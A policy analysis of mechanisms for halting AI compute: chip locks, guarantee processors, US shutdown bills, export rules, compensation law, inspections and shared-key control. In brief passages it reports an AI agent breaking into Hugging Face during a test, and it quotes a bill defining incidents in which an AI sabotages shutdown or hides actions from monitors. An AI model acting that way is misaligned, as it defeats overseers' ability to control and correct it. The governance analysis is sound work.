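A simple off-switch cannot distinguish a banned training run from weather forecasting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could. A small "guarantee processor" added to each AI chip, or to a group of chips, would monitor the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure would protect both the guarantee processor and the AI chips.

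The guarantee processor could limit the compute used to train a model, or require a licence only for work above a compute threshold. It could also stop a chip that failed a location check, or require several governments to approve a large training run. Owners would have to install updates regularly, perhaps every three months, or the guarantee processor would block the chip. The parties to an agreement could use these updates to change the rules without replacing the hardware.

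Enforcing a compute limit requires an accurate count across many chips, but a simple running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back with a reported total of 3,000. If A added that total to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations, although the two chips had performed only 3,000.

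Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) solves this with a separate entry for each chip. Every guarantee processor sends its whole list with the data, and the receiver keeps the higher figure for each chip. In the example, A would list 2,000 operations for itself and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, small compared with the gigabytes chips typically exchange.

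An operator might still stop just below the limit, save the model and load it as the start of a supposedly new run. The guarantee processor could slow this down by delaying data of unknown origin before it enters the system. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, it would take at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP this way.

The enclosure may be the hardest part to build. Its sensors would have to detect a break-in and immediately wipe the secret keys or destroy the chip, for example by applying excessive voltage. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power was off. The enclosure would also have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and ideally technicians would not be able to open it for repairs. IBM and Private Machines sell cryptographic devices with highly rated enclosures that nobody has publicly broken. But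 Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best available enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

Ansari prefers this design to embedded blocks for international verification, because engineers can concentrate their defences on one hardened boundary. But the guarantee processor is also a single point of failure, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much it would slow the AI chip by checking everything that enters and leaves. Engineers could combine the two designs, and Petrie lists secure enclosures as an additional defence for embedded blocks.

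Chips could also be slowed down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* simulated an A100, an older Nvidia chip, running inference. Restricting its shared cache, a store of frequently used data, to an eighth of the normal size slowed prompt processing by up to 80 percent. This had little effect on how fast the chip wrote answers, but increasing the cache's response time eightfold cut that speed by 80 percent. The method could therefore target one phase of inference. The simulations did not cover training.

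Under a strict agreement, slowing chips would be a poor substitute for stopping them. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which chips would drop to 1 percent of normal performance when their licences expired. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would still do as much work as 1,000 running normally, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

### What engineers have built so far

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Embedded off-switches, remote disabling and flexible guarantees are at the level "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Hardware that requires several parties to sign before a training run can start is at the lowest level, "speculative".

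Some of the components are further along. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype for flexible guarantees that precisely measures a chip's power use, though measuring power is much easier than enforcing a rule. Ansari notes that Intel On Demand, a commercial system, unlocks processor features by licence. It shows that customers will accept some licensed hardware, but Intel did not design it to withstand attacks by a government with its own laboratories.

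Nvidia has since released two products that people could easily mistake for chip locks. In September 2026 it announced Sentry, which runs on a separate processor and can quarantine a misbehaving AI agent within milliseconds. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes it as a safety net rather than a universal off-switch. Like a guarantee processor, Sentry cannot be reached by the software it polices, but it is meant to protect a data centre from a rogue agent, not to restrain the data centre's owner.

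Nvidia also makes Fleet Intelligence, software for monitoring chips across many data centres. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software could not disable a GPU or change its behaviour, and that customers could decline to use it. Nvidia now requires foreign cloud companies to use it but has not said what penalties they would face for ignoring the requirement, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

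| Approach | What exists | Can it cover chips already sold? | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licences | Design, plus security features already in H100s | Yes, through an update | One year to deploy (2024 estimate) |
| Embedded off-switches | Circuit-level design | No | Several years |
| Flexible guarantees, added to existing chips | Designs and a power-measuring prototype | Yes, with added hardware | Under two years to design and test one version (2024 estimate) |
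| Flexible guarantees, built into new chips | Designs | No | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier |
| Graded slowdown | Simulation | No | No estimate |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs | Yes | Available now, but only checks identity and location |

### The problem of chips already sold

Nobody can add circuits inside a finished chip. Embedded off-switches would therefore work only in future chips, and the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in use in March 2026 would continue to run without them.

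Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a built-in lock to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. If they started in January 2027, frontier development would require locked chips starting sometime between late 2030 and late 2034.

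Even this is optimistic for a strict agreement, because an old chip that is too slow to compete at the frontier may still be fast enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly predicts that older chips will operate for years with limited guarantees or none. Unlocked H100s would remain a concern until they wore out or inspectors confirmed that their owners had removed or destroyed them.

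Firmware updates would reach existing chips much sooner, if their owners installed them. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law or as a condition of buying more chips, and that manufacturers could require it to keep the warranty valid. The chip could then produce signed evidence that it was running the new version. These incentives would work on companies that want to keep doing business with Nvidia, but not on someone who has already hidden a stock of chips.

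Technicians could also fit a guarantee processor to an existing server. Petrie and Aarne consider the network controller that connects each AI chip to the wider cluster the most promising place, because data passes through it and technicians can replace it. An owner could detach this hardware more easily than a lock inside the chip, so it would need an enclosure, seals or cameras. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. Fitting it would take longer, and would be possible only at sites inspectors already knew about.

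Inspectors who know where a chip is can already have it unplugged. A lock would still be worthwhile if it let permitted work continue without constant supervision, or stopped the chip after the inspectors had left. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend developing simpler licensing alongside flexible guarantees, which they regard as conceptual. That seems sensible, since a weak lock on existing chips would be available years before a strong one on new chips.

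The timetable for replacing old chips also depends on factories making new ones. Petrie and Aarne base their estimate on the rapid growth of the world's computing capacity, and note that slower growth would lengthen the timetable. An agreement that stopped chip production would therefore leave unlocked chips in place for longer, unless it allowed factories to make locked chips and required owners to exchange their old chips for locked ones.

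## What legal powers would a halt need?

Almost every step in a halt needs legal authority. For example, a government would need a law to make owners exchange unlocked chips for locked ones. An international halt depends on four linked powers. A treaty obliges each state to stop unauthorised compute on its territory, and national law imposes a matching duty on companies. An official uses that law to order a particular operator to stop, and other states have a right to check that the operator has done so.

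If inspectors at a data centre in Texas cannot establish what 1,000 H100s are doing, the MIRI draft requires the operator to power them off. But the treaty binds the United States, not the company, so unless Congress has passed a law to carry it out, the company can refuse, and a court might well support it. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court decided that Texas did not have to follow an International Court of Justice ruling that the United States must review the convictions of a group of Mexican prisoners. President George W. Bush had told state courts to comply, but Congress had not made the obligation part of American law. A president cannot easily fill such a gap alone. In 1952 the Court ruled that Harry Truman had no power to seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

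The order also has to apply to whoever controls the electricity. One company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent the chips to customers. Appeals would have to come after the shutdown, since a large cluster can exceed the draft's training limit within hours.

If other states have no right to check, they can rely only on the government's word that the chips are off. A country can also act without a treaty, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5, but it can then reverse its decision whenever it likes, which gives a rival little reason to stop as well.

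### American shutdown bills

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains the most detailed shutdown power now before Congress. The Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop inference on a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The department could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", such as an AI system sabotaging an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

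A company that received an order would have to save the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would check that it had complied, by inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while it did so. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

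Fines for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. The bill applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and a company just above that threshold could lose all of that revenue in 25 days. The largest developers could afford the fines for longer, so the attorney general's power to take a violator to court might matter more than the fines.

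These provisions cover three of the four things a halt needs from national law: a duty, an order and a domestic check. However, they target models in service, and the bill mentions compute mainly as something the department might have companies throttle. None of the required abilities concerns training. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not cover the incident that preceded it, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, but the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The department could widen some definitions in its yearly rule updates.

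The bill's size threshold is also far too high for a strict treaty. The bill covers only AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million hours. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 140 times the MIRI draft's ceiling for training. A training run at that ceiling would cost about $700,000.

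Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

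The Republican senator John Kennedy has separately proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. He said it would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, and that the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked Kennedy's attempt to fast-track it on 16 September. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Thomas Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later, as ITPro notes. As Kennedy described it, the Act would cover models, not compute, and would give officials no power to order a halt.

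The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering training. Under it, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). But a treaty would make a training run illegal because of its size, and it would be hard to argue that every run above 10²⁴ FLOP threatened an imminent catastrophe. The bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, may also go ahead with a new version without her Republican co-author (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

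The most far-reaching proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government had guidelines in place, according to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By contrast, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of 2 June sets up voluntary testing and expressly does not authorise compulsory licences for new models.

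### The rule on renting American chips abroad

One American rule already in force regulates compute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued it in November 2026. Its stated aim, in BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on American chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

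According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These companies have their headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that share work count together towards the threshold.

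Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 this gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

A Chinese company could rent slightly fewer than that without triggering the rule and complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 15 days. It could do the same at a second, unconnected data centre.

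The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a foreign data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount of computing to one of these companies, it needs American permission even though the chips have not moved. This is close to what a treaty would require, because it makes the legality of a chip depend on how it is used. But the restriction depends on who the customer is, so the same data centre could train a model of any size for a British company.

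BIS may not have the authority to go this far. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that renting out computing was outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the House passed such a bill, but it has not become law. BIS nevertheless maintains that its rules have barred rentals of this kind since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A halt based on export law would be open to the same challenge, so a clear statute would be safer.

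### Why export controls cannot switch chips off

American export law applies to chips abroad because the United States attaches conditions to goods that contain or depend on its technology. The United States can fine or prosecute people who break these conditions, and refuse to supply them again. But it cannot simply send officials into a Malaysian data centre to cut the power, because under international law a state needs permission to enforce its laws on another state's territory.

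Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company and large Nvidia customer, is suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department added it and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November, which means American suppliers need a licence to sell them controlled goods. The listing can cut Megaspeed off from new chips, but it does not cut power to the chips already in its data centres.

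BIS has also been reluctant to interfere with chips already in use. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) describes guidance in which BIS told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", its new reading of the rules did not require them to stop using their chips. An order to stop would have put more pressure on operators, but if they refused, the host country's government would still have had to enforce it.

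Export controls would help a treaty mainly by providing records and bargaining power. Under the November rule, exporters should keep evidence of how foreign data centres check their customers' identity and ownership, which treaty inspectors could compare with declared workloads. A supplier country could also refuse to export chips unless the buyer's government agreed in advance to inspections and shutdown orders.

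### Compensation for owners

A halt would leave companies with expensive chips that they could not fully use. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation", and a treaty does not override it. The clause usually gives owners a claim for money afterwards, but it would seldom let them block the halt.

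Whether the government must pay the chips' owners depends heavily on what it does with the chips. In 1942 it ordered many American gold mines to close, to free workers and equipment for the war. The Supreme Court decided in United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co. (1958) that the mines' owners were owed nothing, because the government had neither taken possession of the mines nor used them. But in 1951 the Court had required compensation for a coal company whose mine the government had seized and run to prevent a strike. An order to power chips off in place is more like the gold-mine order. Moving chips to a government facility, or destroying them, would give their owners a stronger case for compensation.

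When a rule restricts property without seizing it, courts generally weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Chip owners could argue that a temporary ban would hurt them more, because land keeps its value during such a ban while an AI chip lasts only a few years. But the Court has also said that owners of commercial goods should expect new regulations, even ones that make the goods worthless.

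Continuous inspection could also count as a taking of property. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, but it made an exception for reasonable inspections that are a condition of a licence or permit. Congress should therefore require a licence to operate a large cluster and make inspectors' access a condition of it.

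Compensating chip owners could be expensive, but not prohibitively so. Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing H100s works out at $30,000 per chip, so buying a million from their owners would cost about $30 billion. The MIRI draft would reduce this cost by letting owners keep their chips and use them for permitted work.

### Chinese and European law

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and require developers to restrict them, recall them or withdraw them from the market. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties.

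The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers over products. It does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, or to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission probably could not act against a company that trained a forbidden model in Finland and never released it, so the EU or its member states would need a new law to stop the training.

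Europe is better placed to find the data centres because a separate EU energy law requires operators to report every year on those with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, the equivalent of about 500 H100s. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, like the American Constitution, requires fair compensation when a government takes property, but lets governments regulate its use in the general interest.

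China's main rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, have a similar gap. They let regulators suspend services offered to the public in China that break the rules, but they exempt models that developers do not offer to the public. The Chinese government has nevertheless shown it can halt computing without a special statute. In 2021 it cracked down on cryptocurrency mining, which also uses buildings full of specialised chips. Officials in Sichuan told electricity companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within days, and other provinces issued similar orders.

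The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's recorded share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from almost half to about zero by July 2021. By September it was back to around 22 percent, apparently because miners had carried on in secret. A lack of legal power seems unlikely to prevent a Chinese halt. The harder problem for other states would be confirming that the chips had stayed off, and Chinese law gives foreign inspectors no general right to check.

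### Consent to inspection

Inspectors can enter another country lawfully if its government agrees, and a treaty lets the government agree in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best model because it covers thousands of private factories that make chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Each member must declare relevant sites, accept routine inspections and pass laws that bind its own people and companies. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse.

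Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection can protect secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or limiting which rooms inspectors enter. It has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. The MIRI draft allows only 24 hours, which seems sensible for chips because moving them out of a building removes most of the evidence of what they were computing, whereas chemicals leave residues that inspectors can test for. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so this power is much less tested than routine inspection.

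In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 makes the convention's prohibitions criminal law. A company can refuse to let inspectors in, but the government can then ask a judge for a warrant. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause. Once a warrant is issued, obstructing the inspectors is illegal. Owners can sue the government for compensation if inspectors' actions amount to taking their property.

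When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it weakened the treaty in two ways that it might well repeat for AI. The implementing Act lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Convention contains no such exception. The Act also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. A similar rule for compute would ban taking checkpoints out of the country, which inspectors could accept if the trusted cluster that reran the training was in the United States. A presidential right of refusal would do more damage, because the most worrying secret cluster would probably belong to the military or an intelligence agency.

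Late national legislation delayed American inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty bound the United States from April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing Act until October 1998, and inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000. To meet the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for registering clusters, states would need to have their national laws ready before that agreement took effect.

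### Taiwan's nuclear inspections

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would object if it signed a treaty as one. Nuclear inspectors have worked around the same difficulty for more than fifty years. The government in Taipei ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. It lost China's seat at the United Nations the next year, and the IAEA then recognised Beijing as China's only government. Taipei still considers itself bound by the treaty, although the IAEA does not treat Taiwan as a member state.

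The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under older agreements, chiefly one it made with Taipei and the United States in 1971. The United States has had great influence over the arrangement because it supplied reactors and fuel on condition that Taiwan used them peacefully. In 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of secret weapons work, the United States pressured Taiwan into shutting down a research reactor that could have produced plutonium for bombs.

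A similar agreement could let the Coalition Technical Body watch TSMC's factories without settling Taiwan's status. The United States and the Netherlands could offer continued supplies of chip-making equipment in return, as the United States once did with nuclear fuel. China would have to tolerate the arrangement, as it has in the nuclear case. But Taiwan's economy depends on chips far more than it did on reactors, so Taipei would probably ask for more in exchange.

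### What governments have agreed so far

No government has yet accepted an international duty to halt AI compute. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. An auditor might discover a dangerous training run, but a company's promise to hire one doesn't give officials the power to stop the run or China the right to see the audit results.

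The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Either side could use the channel to warn the other about a suspicious cluster, but neither would have to let the other inspect it.

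Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks included that commitment. As reported, none of these understandings provides for inspections or shutdowns, and even the most specific, the military commitment, concerns only how people use AI.

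## Who would control the switch, and how could it be misused?

If the United States and China agreed to halt unauthorised compute, they would have to settle who could order a halt. One state, or the chipmakers under its laws, could control everyone's chips. Each state could control only the chips on its own territory. Several states could share control, so that chips run only while all of them agree. Or an international body could decide, under voting rules its members had accepted.

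Two hypothetical cases help to compare these arrangements. In the first, the United States secretly trains a model above the legal limit in a military data centre. In the second, a rival falsely accuses Malaysia of secretly training a model on 1,000 H100s that are really serving a chatbot. A good arrangement would stop the American training run and leave the Malaysian chatbot running.

| Who has control | American violation | False accusation against Malaysia |
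|---|---|---|
| One state or its chipmakers | Nobody else can stop it if that state is the United States | The controlling state can halt the chips, and nobody can overrule it |
| Each state, for its own chips | It continues unless the American government stops itself | The chips keep running unless Malaysia gives in to pressure |
| Several states, which must all agree before chips may run | Any other controlling state can stop it, if the chips have working locks | Any controlling state can halt the chips |
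| An international body | Depends on whether the United States has a veto | Depends on whether Malaysia has a vote, a friend with a veto, or a right of appeal |

None of the four arrangements reliably handles both cases. Control by one state would be quickest to set up, because Nvidia designs most AI chips and has to obey American law, but China would have very little reason to join. National control is closest to past practice. Scher and colleagues note that under the main American-Soviet missile treaties, each side carried out its own obligations while the other checked. Petrie, whose chip locks could work under any of these arrangements, treats who should authorise use as a separate question and mentions domestic regulators and treaty members as candidates.

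### Permission to run and orders to stop

States that share control still have to decide which actions require their agreement. Requiring unanimous consent to run the chips lets any one state halt them, while requiring it to stop the chips lets any one state, including the violator, keep them running.

There are compromises between these extremes. If *k* out of *n* states must sign a licence, the number of refusals needed to halt the chips is:

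refusals needed = *n* − *k* + 1

If chips need signatures from three of five states to keep running, any three states can halt them by refusing to sign. A treaty could instead let the chips run until three states order them to stop. Three states could halt the chips under either rule, but if the states are deadlocked or lose contact, the chips would stop under the first rule and keep running under the second.

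Suppose each of five states has a 1 percent chance in any month of wrongly refusing to sign a licence, through a mistake or in bad faith. If all five must sign, an innocent owner has about a 45 percent chance of at least one interruption in a year. If any three signatures are enough, the chance falls to about 1 in 8,500. That figure is too low, because it assumes states refuse independently and allies would probably refuse together. A majority rule also helps a guilty state that has enough allies. For example, the United States could keep a secret training run going with its own signature and two others.

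Shared control can make coercion easier. If licences need both American and Chinese signatures, either government could withhold its signature to win a trade dispute with Malaysia, whereas under American control alone only the United States could.

Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option for states worried about withdrawals: installing mutual kill switches in large clusters, so that the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's. China could then stop the American training run, but it would have to expect retaliation. The United States would be risking more compute, since American companies own most of the world's AI compute. A permanent shutdown also couldn't be reversed if it were a mistake. Licences seem better in this respect, because the signers can start issuing them again.

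### The vetoes in the MIRI draft

Some provisions of the MIRI draft require agreement before AI compute can run, while others require agreement before it can be stopped. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a medium-sized training run in writing, so either the United States or China can block it. This applies to everyone's training runs, including Malaysia's.

Under the draft agreement, the Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and can act only if both agree. Each can also veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body. The United States could therefore apparently block an order to power off unverifiable chips in its own military data centre, a challenge inspection there, and a finding that it had broken the agreement. Built-in locks would not change this, because the draft gives the same Council the power to deactivate chips remotely.

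Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has almost the opposite voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. This rule would not work with the two-member Council in the MIRI draft, because a dispute between the United States and China would leave nobody to vote. The Council can expand, but stopping a violator would become even harder if every new member got a veto.

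Scher and colleagues include the vetoes because they think no agreement is viable without both countries, and neither is likely to accept being outvoted on its own security. They also want changes to need the agreement of only a few parties, so that the rules can keep up with AI.

To partly offset this weakness, the draft has the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, using their own intelligence agencies. The Technical Body must give both countries everything it receives or produces, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, without filtering it. Scher and colleagues want a second check in case the first fails, and they believe neither country would rely on anyone else's analysis. If the United States blocked an inspection, China could not get inside the building, but it would still have the monitoring data and its own satellites and informants.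 It would probably treat the veto itself as suspicious, and it could decide for itself how to respond.

Other members have no equivalent right to the raw data. Malaysia would be fairly safe from a false accusation by one of the two leading countries as long as the other disagreed. If both believed the accusation, or found it convenient, the Council could order an inspection, find a violation and require Malaysia to give up its chips. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but the Council decides whether it has violated the agreement.

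The Council can also amend the treaty without other members' consent, and a state that leaves has to remove or disable its large clusters. Malaysia would be accepting rules that two other countries could rewrite. It might still join, since non-members would find it very hard to buy AI chips.

### Splitting the signing keys

If chips have locks, whoever can sign usage licences controls the switch. A state that stole the signing key could ignore the treaty's voting rules. Petrie therefore recommends a quorum system, in which several independent parties must cooperate to use the key.

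One way to split a key uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives the United States the point (1, 10), China the point (2, 13) and a third party the point (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers, and when more than two parties must agree, they use curves that take more points to determine.

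Reassembling the key is risky because anyone who sees it can then sign licences alone. With a threshold signature, each party instead uses its share to make a partial signature, and these combine into a full signature that the chip accepts. The parties can also create their shares jointly, so the whole key never exists in one place.

Splitting a key involves a trade-off between theft, which frees the chips, and loss, which disables them. With five shares, the numbers are:

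| Shares needed to sign | Stolen shares that free the chips | Lost shares that disable the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Backups of the signing key protect against its loss, but each copy could be stolen. Petrie suggests storing encrypted backups in widely separated places and using hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from any one theft.

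Theft of the signing key would probably be worse for a treaty than its loss. If the parties lost the key, they would know immediately, and chips would stop over the following days as their licences ran out. A thief could sign licences for years without anyone noticing. Even if the parties did notice, they could not cancel the stolen key in Petrie's main design, because the chip's matching public key is permanent.

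The permanent key also causes a problem when a state leaves the agreement. The remaining parties could divide the same key into new shares, but anyone who combined enough of the old shares could still use it. The key would be secure only if enough holders had deleted their old shares.

### Objections from Nvidia, China and importing states

In late July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China called in Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documentation. American politicians' calls for chips that verify their own location led to the questioning, according to Republic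 World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

Nvidia denied that any kill switch existed. It objected to kill switches on security grounds and warned that they would damage trust in American technology. It pointed out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar use its processors, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

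Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips that foreign customers trust, but the objection is still serious. The hospital example is weaker, since a treaty could require locks on data-centre AI chips but not on scanners.

The Clipper Chip, Nvidia's main precedent, is less clear-cut than Nvidia suggests. The American government planned to split each key between two agencies, which did little to reassure critics because both belonged to the same government. The chip's best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. An equivalent flaw in an AI chip would let its owner escape the lock, but it would not let a hacker switch off a hospital's chips.

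Nvidia initially resisted proposals for tracking hardware, saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. It has since become more willing to track its chips, and its Fleet Intelligence software is now compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. The software is not secret and cannot switch chips off, but a foreign customer might still object that its location checks serve American government audits.

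China objected to a switch that the United States might control, which leaves open whether it would accept one if it shared control. In November 2026 its commerce ministry responded to the American rule on renting chips abroad by promising countermeasures to "firmly safeguard national sovereignty, security, and development interests", as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. A remote switch would presumably provoke an even stronger reaction.

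Countries that import chips have a similar worry and less power to retaliate. In *'Kill switch'*, an opinion column in an Indian newspaper, Sharma (2026) gives the example of an active defence system that stops because American export rules oblige the chipmaker to disable it. Sharma knows of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has admitted disabling chips over an export violation. Sharma also says that chipmakers can already shut down chips through their tracking systems, which conflicts with Nvidia's denial and with Sharma's remark that ordinary commercial chips usually have no kill switch.

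Importers already depend on supplier countries for new chips. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A remote switch would extend that dependence to chips a country had already bought. The same article reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose more about who buys its chips, to help prevent illegal re-exports. Importing governments may therefore welcome some tracking but still refuse to let anyone abroad switch off their chips.

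### Mistakes, appeals and compensation

Even honest controllers would halt some innocent work by mistake. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centres a month with a test that catches every violator but wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites. If one site is cheating, the test will flag about 11 sites, 10 of them innocent. Since the MIRI draft does not require proof of a violation, inspectors should recheck flagged sites by another method before shutting down their chips.

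Published designs would answer part of Nvidia's objection, because outsiders could check them for hidden controls. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia has open-sourced the part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on customers' machines so that operators can audit what it collects. Petrie also wants auditors to take apart a sample of finished chips, because the factory might not have followed the published design.

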